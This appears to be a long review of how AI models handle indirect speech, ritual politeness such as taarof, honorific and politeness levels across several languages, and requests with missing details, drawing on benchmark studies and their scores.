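The main comparison covered Australian English, German, Canadian French, Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish. Speakers of all five most often used conventionally indirect requests such as "Could you…?" and rarely used hints. Argentinian Spanish speakers were the most direct, followed by Hebrew speakers, and Australian English speakers were the least direct. Directness also depended heavily on the situation. People were much more direct when writing the words of a police officer telling a driver to move a car than those of a student asking to borrow someone's notes.

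None of the five languages is East Asian, so the study can't show that Japanese, Korean or Chinese speakers hint more than others. It also recorded what students thought they would say to another person, and people may well be blunter with software because they can't offend it.

### High-context and low-context cultures

Claims that East Asians communicate indirectly often rest on a distinction the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall made in 1976. He called communication low-context when the listener knows very little and the speaker has to spell out nearly everything, and high-context when the listener already has the background and the speaker can leave most of it out. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction to explain why context matters so much in Korean, and cites a list of high-context nations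 that includes Japan, China, Greece and Spain.

The distinction between high-context and low-context communication is useful for describing situations. A colleague at the next desk shares much more context with the user than a newly opened chatbot does, whatever language the user speaks.

The evidence for ranking whole nations as high-context or low-context is weak. In *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008), Peter Cardon reviewed 224 journal articles on business and technical communication. He found that researchers had tested few of the claims built on Hall's model, and that the most frequently tested ones had often failed, especially those about directness. In *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?* (2011), Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon reviewed studies that classify countries this way. They found contradictory results and judged the usual classifications flawed or, at best, very limited.

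Even if the national rankings were sound, they would tell an assistant little about a particular user. Spanish is spoken in both Spain, which is on the high-context list, and Argentina, whose speakers were the most direct in the request study. People who share a language can also differ in how they interpret the same words. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested this for taarof, a form of ritual politeness in Iran in which people often don't mean an offer or a refusal literally. In situations that called for taarof, 11 native Persian speakers gave the expected response 82% of the time, and 11 heritage speakers did so 60% of the time. Heritage speakers typically learn a language from their family while living in a country where most people speak another.

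An assistant that assumes every Persian speaker is practising taarof, or every Japanese speaker is hinting, will often be wrong. The user's earlier messages are probably a better guide. If someone has typed ten blunt commands in a row, their next message is unlikely to be a hint.

### Offers and refusals that are not meant

In Gohari Sadr and colleagues' opening example, an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger at the end of the ride, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, so it would be a mistake to thank the driver and get out.

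The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios of this kind, and in 70% of them Iranian custom called for taarof. They ran five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply met the expectation. When taarof was expected, the models got 34% to 42% right, about the same as 11 non-Iranian participants (42%). When it was out of place, they got 76% to 93% right. A reply could be polite and still fail to meet the expectation. An automatic classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% of its replies in taarof situations were what an Iranian would expect.

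These scores came from scenarios written in English. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English replies showed. Applying taarof to Persian prompts helps users who follow the custom, but it could lead a model to misread a heritage speaker who writes in Persian and means exactly what they say.

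Only about a quarter of the scenarios tested whether a model could recognise someone else's taarof. In the rest, the model had to start the ritual or return it. Assistants rarely need to do that on their own behalf and are more likely to deal with taarof in other people's messages. If an Iranian supplier writes that there is no need to pay and the user asks for a reply, a warm thank-you note accepting the offer could damage the relationship.

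Similar customs exist in India. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, all written by native speakers. In one item, a woman answers an invitation with the Hindi phrase *dekhte hain, try karungi*, "let's see, I'll try". Models predicted that she would come, but native speakers hear a polite no. In another, a young relative at a Malayalam wedding says "this wasn't necessary" while accepting a gift of money. Models interpreted this as a refusal.

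An assistant that keeps a guest list would be wrong to count a woman who says "let's see, I'll try" as a yes. Some people who say this do turn up, so marking her as "probably not" would be safer than removing her from the list.

### Models err on the literal side

When models fail these tests, they usually take the words literally. Singh and colleagues included literal readings among the wrong answers to their multiple-choice questions. The five models they tested, which ranged from 8 billion to 111 billion parameters, chose the literal reading in 59% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

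Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, found the same tendency with 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin. The questions cover eight kinds of implied meaning, from irony to indirect requests. When a speaker expressed a request or intention indirectly, more than 84% of the models' errors in both languages were literal readings.

But the better models now make few such errors. These are some of the scores on indirect speech:

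| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 37% |

The questions were short, purpose-written scenarios, with only about 20 of this kind in each language, so a difference of a few points means little. But the smallest Llama model's drop from 88% to 37% is too large to dismiss, and it matters because developers often choose small models to run on phones and other devices.

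Cao and colleagues also took longer dialogues from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. These tested humour, irony and remarks that openly break one of Grice's maxims, but not indirect requests as such. Every model did worse on these dialogues than on the purpose-written questions. Ten native English speakers and ten native Mandarin speakers answered the same questions. On the remarks that broke a maxim, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87% in English, compared with 79% for people, and 90% in Mandarin, compared with 91% for people. Most other models scored well below people.

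People and models also made different kinds of mistakes in the Mandarin dialogues, though the differences were much smaller in English. When a Mandarin remark was ironic, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of people's. When a remark broke a conversational maxim, 72% of people's errors came from inferring the wrong hidden meaning, compared with 41% of the models'. People made only about 20 errors on each type of remark, so their percentages are rough. An assistant that misses the hint in "It's cold in here" is likely to reply with a remark about the weather.

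Telling a model to think step by step doesn't reliably fix this. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a general instruction to reason first slightly raised the share of errors that were literal readings. Asking the model to consider what the speaker believed and intended lowered that share, but some models then chose a different wrong answer. An earlier study, Park, Lee and colleagues' *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (2024), also found that step-by-step reasoning tended to encourage literal readings. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so their results may not apply to assistants that use it.

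### When people also fail or disagree

Koo and colleagues' Korean test shows why a model's score should be compared with a human score. Its 240 items come in pairs that put the same statement in two different situations. When a husband says "It's nice outside" because his wife has asked about the weather, he is simply giving information. When a wife says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all day, it is a suggestion to go out. The researchers gave the test to 12 models, most of them from 2024, and to 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30. Both groups had to choose which of four acts, such as informing or suggesting, the speaker was performing.

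People scored 78% overall, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 72%. The gap was wider on statements that worked as requests or suggestions. People got 72% of those, Opus 63%, and none of the other models more than 38%. GPT-4 was at 38%, and its 34-point shortfall is a genuine model failure, since ordinary Koreans could usually tell what the speaker wanted. (Opus also did well when it had to explain the speaker's meaning in its own words, but the paper gives two different scores for this, 65% in the abstract and 90% in the results.)

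The answer key is probably wrong on one item, in which a member of staff says "It's sold out" to customers queuing outside a restaurant. This is marked as a suggestion to eat elsewhere, but all 52 native speakers and all 12 models took it as information. The distinction makes little practical difference, because a customer who learns that the food has run out will leave the queue anyway.

People and models were much better at recognising the request in "It's too cold", which the speaker says while pointing at an air conditioner. Of the 52 people, 51 recognised it, as did 10 of the 12 models. The gesture helps a lot because it shows the listener what to change, but a user who types the same words can't point at anything.

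The lack of a human comparison is a problem for *VakyArth*. In a second task, Singh and colleagues asked models whether a given conclusion followed from a remark, contradicted it or did neither. On 25% of these items, every model in the error analysis gave the wrong answer. The researchers take this as a sign that pragmatic reasoning breaks down in all models on these items, and the models' tendency to read remarks literally supports this interpretation. But all 12 models also missed "It's sold out". One native speaker per language wrote the items, and the published results don't include scores from a wider group, so some of the shared failures may come from items with debatable answers.

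For the Japanese benchmark in *文脈の違いに着目した言外の意図理解日本語ベンチマークの構築*, Ogata and Kikuchi (2026) measured disagreement among people before testing any models. They put the same remark after different questions. "Life in bed was hard" means that the hospital was uncomfortable if the question was about conditions there, but that having to keep still was miserable if the question was about having a broken bone in a cast. Three people read each of 779 dialogues and chose the speaker's meaning from a list. An answer counted as correct if at least two of them chose it.

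On the 690 dialogues where the meaning depended on context, GPT-4 scored 83%, GPT-5 84% and Claude 4.5 88%. These models clearly use context rather than just matching a phrase to its usual meaning. It is harder to judge whether 88% is good, because one of the three readers could also disagree with the correct answer, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. GPT-5 beat the much older GPT-4 by less than two points, which may mean that the remaining errors are mostly on dialogues that people also find debatable.

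Ogata and Kikuchi removed from the test the 44 original dialogues for which all three readers chose different answers. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs correct answers, but it means the test can't show whether a model would notice that a remark could mean several things. An assistant has to notice this before it can decide whether to ask what the user meant.

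## Choosing a politeness level the user has not set

An assistant can write the absence message from Osaka without naming the absentee, but it can't write a normal Japanese sentence without choosing a politeness level, because the verb ending expresses one. This is true even of remarks with no social content. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, discusses an example from the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto, who gives three ways to tell someone that today is Saturday:

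- *Kyō wa doyōbi da* (plain)
- *Kyō wa doyōbi desu* (polite)
- *Kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu* (very polite)

There is no neutral fourth version. A speaker can drop the verb and say *kyō wa doyōbi*, but that sounds casual too. Asking the user doesn't avoid the choice either, because the question also needs a verb ending. To ask whom it should tell, the assistant could say *Dare ni tsutaeru?*, as a friend would, or *Donata ni otsutae shimashō ka?*, as a receptionist would.

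The assistant has to decide how to address the user and, separately, how a text it writes for the user should address the recipient. It may be polite to the user while drafting a chatty note to the user's sister. Mistakes in the draft do more harm, because a manager who receives a rude message will blame the user, whereas a user who finds the assistant stiff can ask it to be less formal.

### How languages mark politeness

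In most languages, the word for "you" doesn't require choosing a politeness level. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* compares 207 languages and finds no politeness distinction in 136 of them. Another 49 have two levels and 15 have more. In the other 7, including Thai, speakers avoid pronouns to be polite.

German has the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*. Helmbrecht describes *Sie* as the default between adults who aren't close, and *du* as the likely choice between relatives, close friends, colleagues and university students. French *tu* and *vous* and Spanish *tú* and *usted* work broadly the same way. Speakers of these languages have to choose only when a sentence addresses someone, so the German for "I will be absent tomorrow" is the same whoever reads it.

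Bangla (Bengali) has three words for "you". *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes *apni* as the form for elders, authority figures and strangers. *Tumi* is for peers and is also a polite way to address someone younger or lower in rank, while *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. The verb changes too, so leaving out the pronoun doesn't hide the choice. "Are going" is *jacchen* with *apni*, *jaccho* with *tumi* and *jacchis* with *tui*.

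Korean puts the listener's level in the verb ending. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation of Banking App*, list six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. With the other four, a customer can ask a bank's chatbot to open an account by ending the request in any of these ways:

| Ending | Effect |
|---|---|
| 해 주십시오 (*hae jusipsio*) | Formal and respectful |
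| 해 줘요 (*hae jwoyo*) | Polite but less formal |
| 해 줘 (*hae jwo*) | Casual |
| 해 줘라 (*hae jwora*) | Talks down to the listener |

Korean and Japanese speakers can also show respect for the people a sentence is about, separately from respect for the listener. In Japanese, "I'll go" can be *iku* (plain), *ikimasu* (polite to the listener) or *mairimasu*, which adds the same polite ending to a humble verb that lowers the speaker.

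### Power and solidarity

In the classic account of how speakers choose, *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman use T for any familiar "you" and V for any polite one, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*. They argue that the choice depends on two aspects of a relationship, power and solidarity.

Power is the degree to which one person can control another's behaviour. The more powerful person says T and gets V back, as medieval nobles did with commoners and parents did with their children. Solidarity is what people share, such as a family, a profession or a political cause. Two people with a lot in common say T to each other, and two with little in common say V.

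The two rules conflict over people such as waiters, whom a customer outranks but doesn't know, and parents, who are both powerful and close. Brown and Gilman conclude that speakers usually chose by power in these cases until well into the nineteenth century, and had since come to choose by solidarity. They asked foreign students in Boston about six such relationships. Only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian had one person saying T and the other V. The respondents were 81 men from well-off professional families, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a French farmer spoke.

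One trace of power remained. The suggestion to switch to T came more gracefully from the older, richer or more senior person.

Both rules favor V when an assistant addresses a user, because the user gives the instructions and the two have no shared history at the start of a conversation. The user should also be the one to propose a switch to T. For a message to someone else, the assistant needs to know whether the sender or the recipient ranks higher and how close they are. A job title usually indicates rank but not closeness.

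Brown and Gilman worked mainly from five closely related European languages and treated their conclusions as still needing to be tested on other languages. The decline of the power rule is therefore a poor guide to Korean or Bangla, where an older person may still use a familiar form and expect a respectful one in return.

### Strategy or social convention

Why do people bother to be polite? Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, treat it as a strategy for protecting what they call face. Negative face is the wish to be free from imposition, and positive face is the wish for approval. Requests, orders and even thanks can threaten one or the other, and speakers choose their words to reduce the threat. In Brown and Levinson's model, the weight of a threat is a sum:

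W = D + P + R

The weight of an act depends on the social distance between speaker and listener (D), the listener's power over the speaker (P) and how large an imposition the act is in that culture (R). The greater the weight, the more a speaker will hedge, apologise or hint. Telling a manager that you will miss a meeting has a high P and a fairly low R. Asking the same manager to chair the meeting in your place has a higher R and needs more softening.

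Matsumoto's Saturday example is awkward for this theory because the remark threatens nobody's face, yet a Japanese speaker still has to choose between *da* and *desu*. Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, argued in 1989 that speakers make this choice mostly through *wakimae*, or "discernment", which means following the conventions for the setting and for each person's rank and role. She contrasted this with "volition", the deliberate use of strategies such as joking or seeking agreement. She argued that discernment plays a larger part in Japanese and volition a larger part in American English.

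Pizziconi accepts that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms but disputes the contrast between the languages. Ide herself had described, in earlier work, people who dropped honorifics to create intimacy or used them to keep others at a distance, which is more than obeying a rule. *Honorifics*, a later essay on Japanese, goes further and argues that variation is the norm. A Japanese user may therefore have a reason to depart from convention, and an assistant that "corrects" the politeness level of the user's draft could spoil the intended effect.

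Ide's view implies that the assistant should set the default level from the roles and the setting, whatever the message is about. Brown and Levinson's implies that it should also consider how much the message asks of the recipient. An assistant can do both, because convention is the better guide to verb endings and forms of address, while the size of the imposition is the better guide to apologies, reasons and hedges. Adding apologies to a message to a manager won't make up for the wrong verb endings.

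### Models tend to be too polite in Bangla

Sijan and colleagues tested whether models can choose the right politeness level when they know the relationship. For the pronoun part of the benchmark, released in March 2026, native speakers wrote 590 short scenarios, such as an elderly aunt affectionately questioning her young niece or a nurse asking an older doctor about a dose. The model had to choose *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*. Annotators accepted two of the three pronouns in 157 scenarios, so random guessing would score 42%.

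The published scores combine these questions with others on titles and kinship terms. Among the 12 models, all from 2024 or 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 81%. GPT-4o scored 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 65% and Llama 3 8B came last with 46%.

When models chose the wrong Bangla pronoun, it was usually too polite. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often chose the polite *apni* where a Bangla speaker would have said *tumi* or *tui*, and errors in the other direction were rare in every model family. Errors were most common in informal settings and when an older person spoke to a younger one. The setting and the participants' relative age were significantly related to errors in all 12 models, but the participants' gender was not significantly related to errors in any of them.

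Sijan and colleagues suggest that models are trained mostly on formal Bangla, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Either way, the models had the relevant facts and were still too polite, so telling an assistant more about the recipient may not be enough to get a natural *tui*.

The researchers could also read how much probability six of the models gave each pronoun. On the scenarios with two acceptable answers, five of the six typically gave almost all of it to one. The question asked for a single conventional form and either answer counted as correct, so this isn't exactly an error. But it means that developers can't use the model's confidence to detect when a second version would be worth offering.

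English pronouns don't mark politeness, but models lean towards distance in English too. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three models to write feedback on performances such as a piano piece. The models hedged and used indirect language more than people did, even where people tended to build rapport. Evaluators still preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons. If the same holds for Bangla or Japanese, training on such preferences could make assistants more formal than users would be themselves.

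### Honorifics for people the text is about

Hindi and Bangla writers also choose a level for the person they are describing. "She is a doctor" in Hindi is either *ve chikitsak hain*, with respect, or *vah chikitsak hai*, without it. A user who asks for a short Hindi profile of a colleague probably won't say which level to use.

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied how Wikipedia's editors use honorifics in Hindi and Bangla. They had GPT-4o label the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 articles in each language, nearly all about people. Native speakers checked 100 per language and agreed with about 93% of the labels in Hindi and 85% in Bangla. Honorific forms appeared in 78% of the Hindi articles and 87% of the Bangla ones.

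Hindi articles were noticeably less respectful towards women. The paper's ratios imply that they used honorifics for about 82% of men and 68% of women, compared with 88% and 85% in Bangla. Malala Yousafzai, for example, gets honorifics in Bangla but not in Hindi. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for fame, age and several other characteristics, but they didn't control for profession. If Hindi Wikipedia has a larger share of actors and athletes among its women, and editors write about those professions less formally, that could explain part of the gap.

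In both languages, editors tended to use honorifics for admired people and withhold them from infamous ones, such as R. E. Dyer, the British officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. They also used honorifics less often for children and foreigners.

The researchers then asked six models to write about people with given characteristics, either directly in Hindi or Bangla or by writing in English and translating the result. These are the percentages of texts with honorific forms when the prompt included a name:

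| Model | Hindi, direct | Hindi, translated | Bangla, direct | Bangla, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 56 | 85 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 38 | 100 | 50 |
| Gemma-7B | 73 | 50 | 27 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 29 | 76 | 35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93 | 64 | 99 | 63 |
| Krutrim-2 | 71 | 35 | 97 | 53 |

In each language, five of the six models used fewer honorifics when they translated from English. The English text has no honorifics to carry over, so the model has to choose the politeness level again, and it evidently chooses differently. A Hindi assistant built by translating English answers will probably be somewhat less polite.

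The models split on gender rather than simply copying Wikipedia's treatment of women. When they wrote directly about named people, GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim were more likely to use honorifics for women than for men in both Hindi and Bangla, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards men. Fame had a more consistent effect. All six models were more likely to use honorifics for famous people than for infamous ones in Hindi, and so were all but Llama in Bangla, since Llama used honorifics for almost everyone.

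These are mostly small, old models, and the study doesn't cover how they address a user or a recipient. But if an assistant writes profiles of ten staff members one at a time for a Hindi newsletter, some may get *ve* and others *vah*, and readers will look for a reason for the difference. The assistant should choose one level for the whole document.

### Addressing the user

The simplest policy is to default to a middle level of politeness, which means *desu* and *-masu* endings in Japanese, *-yo* endings in Korean, *Sie* in German and *apni* in Bangla. This fits Brown and Gilman's account of how strangers address each other, and few users will take offence. The very polite Japanese *de gozaimasu* would make a long conversation tiring.

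Mirroring the user's politeness level sounds friendlier, but a user's phrasing is weak evidence of how they want to be addressed. People type short, plain commands to software because it's quick. And where the choice of form still depends on power, someone who uses a familiar form isn't inviting the listener to do the same. A Korean customer who types 해 줘 (*hae jwo*, a casual "do it for me") to a bank's chatbot may be annoyed by a casual reply. Mirroring makes more sense in German, where a user who writes *du* may well expect *du* in return. In Japanese or Korean, the assistant should probably wait for an explicit invitation before speaking casually, such as タメ口でいいよ (*tameguchi de ii yo*, "you can talk casually").

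Another option is to avoid "you". A German assistant can ask *Wie kann ich helfen?* ("How can I help?") without choosing between informal *dir* and formal *Ihnen*. This works for a sentence or two but becomes awkward when the assistant has to give instructions. It helps very little in Japanese and Korean, because speakers often leave out "you" anyway and the verb ending still shows the politeness level.

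In some languages, speakers replace "you" with a title or a family term. According to LibreTexts' *Other ways of marking politeness*, Malay has no truly neutral native "you", and people use titles and kin terms for those they highly respect. But an assistant needs to know more about someone to choose the right term. Bangla speakers call strangers "brother" or "aunt", and the right word can depend on age, gender and religion. Eleven of the 12 models that Sijan and colleagues tested mixed up Hindu and Muslim kinship terms mainly in one direction. (The paper's text says they used Muslim terms for Hindus, but the caption of its results table says the reverse.) It is safer for an assistant to use *apni*, the polite "you", without a kinship term.

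### Addressing someone else

A polite default is also reasonable when the assistant doesn't know who will receive a message, but it carries a risk. Formal Japanese may seem cold to a spouse or an old friend, or even suggest that the writer is angry.

If the user mentions the recipient's role, the assistant can infer the politeness level from it. "My boss", "a client" and "my little brother" are strong clues. "A colleague" is much weaker, since it could mean a friend of ten years or someone from another department whom the user has never met. If the assistant has permission to read earlier messages between the two people, those are better evidence than a job title because they show how the user actually writes to this person, including departures from convention.

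Offering two versions works well for short texts. Two are usually enough, even in Korean, because the realistic choice is between polite and casual. The assistant should label them by recipient, such as "for a manager" and "for a friend", so that the user doesn't have to think about grammar. For a three-page letter, one polite draft and an offer to make it more casual would be less work to read.

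Asking about the recipient has an advantage over asking which politeness level to use, because the answer often settles the level too. The user left the recipient out of the Osaka request, so one question can fill both gaps. If the user answers only "Sato", the assistant may still need to know whether Sato is the head of the department or the person at the next desk.

### The message to a manager and to a close colleague

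Suppose the user is the absentee. The two messages could look like this:

| | To a manager | To a close colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 明日の会議は欠席いたします。申し訳ございません。<br>*Ashita no kaigi wa kesseki itashimasu. Mōshiwake gozaimasen.* | 明日の会議、欠席するね。ごめん！<br>*Ashita no kaigi, kesseki suru ne. Gomen!* |
| Korean | 내일 회의에 참석하지 못할 것 같습니다. 죄송합니다.<br>*Naeil hoeui-e chamseokhaji mothal geot gatseumnida. Joesonghamnida.* | 내일 회의 못 가. 미안!<br>*Naeil hoeui mot ga. Mian!* |

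All four messages say that Ø can't or won't attend tomorrow's meeting and that Ø is sorry. The Japanese version for the manager uses *itashimasu*, which combines a humble verb with a polite ending. The version for the colleague uses the plain *suru* with a friendly *ne*. The Korean message to the manager literally says that it *seems* Ø won't be able to attend. Its formal ending follows convention, and "it seems" is a softener of the kind Brown and Levinson describe.

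A German assistant could send both people the same first sentence, *Ich kann morgen leider nicht an der Besprechung teilnehmen* ("Unfortunately I can't attend the meeting tomorrow"). It would have to choose only if the user also wanted the minutes, since the manager would probably get *Könnten Sie mir das Protokoll schicken?* and the colleague *Kannst du mir das Protokoll schicken?*

The Japanese message is harder to write if Ms Tanaka is the one who is absent. Ide's *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness* traces Japanese politeness partly to the distinction between *uchi*, the speaker's own group, and *soto*, everyone outside it. A message to the user's own manager should call her *Tanaka-san*, but to a client she is part of the user's group, so the message should call her just *Tanaka* and use the humble *itashimasu* for her absence. The assistant therefore needs to know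 who will read the message to write her name correctly.

If the user is the one who will miss the meeting and the recipient is still unknown, the best single draft is probably 明日の会議は欠席します。すみません。 (*Ashita no kaigi wa kesseki shimasu. Sumimasen.*) A senior manager might find it slightly plain and a friend slightly stiff, but it is unlikely to offend either. An assistant that is supposed to send the message will have to ask who the recipient is anyway, because it doesn't have an address.

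## Answering without asking

If an assistant only has to draft the absence message from Osaka, it can do so without asking who will read it. It can guess silently, state its assumption, cover several interpretations, or leave the missing detail unspecified in the draft. Which of these works depends on how likely the guess is to be right and whether the user will notice a mistake in time to fix it.

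### Guessing silently

A correct silent guess gives users what they wanted with nothing extra to read. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference correct guesses make. They collected 86,052 questions with photos or screenshots from Korean websites and narrowed them down to 653, a set they call HAERAE-Vision. Each question comes with an explicit rewrite, which spells out what the user omitted. One user posted a photo and asked, "How do I remove this?" In the rewrite, "this" becomes the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook. Another user wanted to know if there were more "besides those 3 baby dragons", and the rewrite adds the names of the video game and the quest.

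Models earned points for covering a checklist based on an answer from the website. These are their scores, as percentages:

| Model | Original question | Original, with web search | Rewrite | Rewrite, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | – | 43.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | – | 56.7 | – |

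The rewrite doubled the score of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model tested, and raised GPT-5's score by almost 10 points. A developer who runs a small model to save money therefore risks the largest drop in performance when users are brief.

However, GPT-5.1 wrote the rewrites with access to the image and web search, and could use the website's answer as a guide to what the user meant. Three people then checked all 653 and corrected invented details. The scores therefore measure the benefit of filling the gaps correctly, and a model working alone would sometimes fill them incorrectly. Part of the gain also comes from image recognition, because the model doesn't have to identify a game from a screenshot when the rewrite names it.

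Giving GPT-5 web search with the original wording produced about four-fifths of the benefit of rewriting the request, and the remaining difference was only two points. This supports a milder conclusion than that of Choi and colleagues, who say web search cannot make up for what users leave unsaid because "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for.

The benchmark also favours guessing in one respect, because the researchers tried to remove questions with several valid interpretations. Even when the questions included the missing details, GPT-5 lost more than 40% of the points, partly because it lacked local knowledge. For example, models suggested that orange bags beside a rural road were safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for winter snow.

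Omissions cause a different problem when an assistant looks up documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An incomplete question may lead it to retrieve the wrong document and base its answer on that. Sasaki and Yamamoto (2026), in *日本語 RAG検索における省略由来の曖昧クエリ検知*, tested this with 106 Japanese questions and 106 pages of text, with one page containing the answer to each question. They had GPT-5 Mini shorten each question by dropping a subject, object or modifier. The right page ranked first for 53.8% of the original questions and 34.0% of the shortened ones. It was among the top ten for 83.0% of the originals and 64.2% of the shortened versions.

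This is a harder test than everyday Japanese, because GPT-5 Mini had instructions to make the questions ambiguous, while people mostly leave out what the listener can work out. But a company archive may have thousands of pages that could be mistaken for the right one.

### Noticing that a question is incomplete

An assistant could avoid some bad guesses if it could detect incomplete questions. Sasaki and Yamamoto first tried asking a language model whether each question was ambiguous. It flagged 92.5% of the shortened questions but also 68.9% of the originals, with an average confidence of about 0.9 for both sets. An assistant that relied on these judgments would treat most questions as ambiguous, whether or not they had been shortened. Some of the originals may in fact be ambiguous, though, because each is about a particular document and may be unclear to someone who can't see it.

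The search results were a more useful signal. One page tends to match a complete question much better than the others do, but when something is missing, several pages match moderately well, so their scores are closer together. The standard deviation of the top three scores averaged 0.024 for the original questions and 0.015 for the shortened ones.

Sasaki and Yamamoto also measured how similar the retrieved pages were to one another. They calculated the similarity of every pair and combined the results like this:

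Clarity = average similarity − standard deviation of the similarities

For the top ten pages, clarity averaged 0.58 for the original questions, 0.53 for the shortened ones, and 0.47 for questions on unrelated topics that none of the pages could answer. A low score can therefore mean that the user left something out or that the pages don't contain the answer. In the second case, asking the user to be more specific would waste their time. The averages also don't show how often a cut-off score would misjudge an individual question.

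When an assistant guesses wrong about what a user meant, the user may not notice, even after checking the references. Wen and colleagues made research questions vaguer, for example by replacing a technical term for a class of drugs with "pain relievers", and gave both versions to three research agents. Answers to the vaguer questions met fewer of the criteria for the original questions. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the original questions.

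### Stating the assumption

An assistant can state its assumption in one sentence so that the user can see what it guessed. If it adds that it assumed the absence was the user's own, a user who meant Ms Tanaka can correct it by replying with just her name.

The assistant has to identify its own assumptions, which can be difficult. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) addresses this problem in code that a language model writes from an incomplete description. The model may have to decide how the program stores data or what happens after an error, and it normally doesn't report these choices. AssumptionMiner finds them in the finished code, sorts them into six categories, including data format and security, and lets the developer confirm or change each one. Because it analyses code that has already been written, nobody has to predict which questions to ask.

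The same idea would work well for text in pro-drop languages. After writing a draft, the assistant could compare it with the request and look for any person, date or place that the request didn't mention. This would be especially useful when a user writing in Japanese wants an English email. The assistant has to write "I" or "she" where the Japanese had no subject, and each of those pronouns is an assumption it can check.

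The assistant should mention only the assumptions that the user might dispute and that would change the draft, since few people will read eight notes under a two-line message. It should keep these notes clearly separate from the draft, or the user may paste them into the email to the boss. The user also needs to see them before anything irreversible happens. For example, if the assistant assumes that a message is meant for the whole team, it should say so before sending it.

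### Covering several readings

If an assistant answers each likely reading, the user can pick the right one without sending another message. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this. It lists up to five readings of a request and gives a separate answer to each. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and a reward tells it how good each one was. The reward depended on whether the request was ambiguous:

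- **Ambiguous request:** recall = valid answers found ÷ all valid answers
- **Clear request:** precision = correct answers given ÷ all answers given

If a request has two valid answers and the model gives three, including both valid ones, its recall is 2/2 and it gets the full reward. If it gives three answers to a clear request and only one is correct, its precision is 1/3. The model therefore learns to cover every reading of an ambiguous request but give only one answer to a clear one. Repeating a valid answer in other words earns nothing. For answers in ordinary prose, the model could get partial credit for overlapping words.

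Saparina and Lapata tested the model on ambiguous database requests and on ambiguous questions about a passage of text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave every valid answer. The other models had instructions to look for several readings but no special training.

| Model | Database requests | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, trained | 74.1 | 61.0 |
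| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 3.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 18.3 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 14.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, instructions only | 16.0 | – |

On the database requests, GPT-5.4 found about half of the valid answers on average, and more reasoning effort helped only slightly. The trained model had an advantage in this comparison because its training included requests from the same collection. Its lead was much smaller on a different set of databases, where it gave every valid answer 49% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen3 235B. That is still impressive for a much smaller model.

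Asking a model the same question repeatedly is not a reliable way to get different interpretations. When the untrained 4B model answered each ambiguous database request ten times, without instructions to look for other readings, the ten answers together never covered all the valid readings because it kept choosing the same one. A user who presses "regenerate" hoping for a different interpretation may just get the same one in new words.

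The trained model also gives extra answers to questions that aren't ambiguous. When a question about a passage had only one correct answer, 41% of the model's answers were correct. Some of its interpretations are also duplicates. Of the five it gave for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", four meant the same thing. Labeling each answer with its interpretation makes the extra answers easier to ignore, and human judges found that about 90% of the stated interpretations fit their answers.

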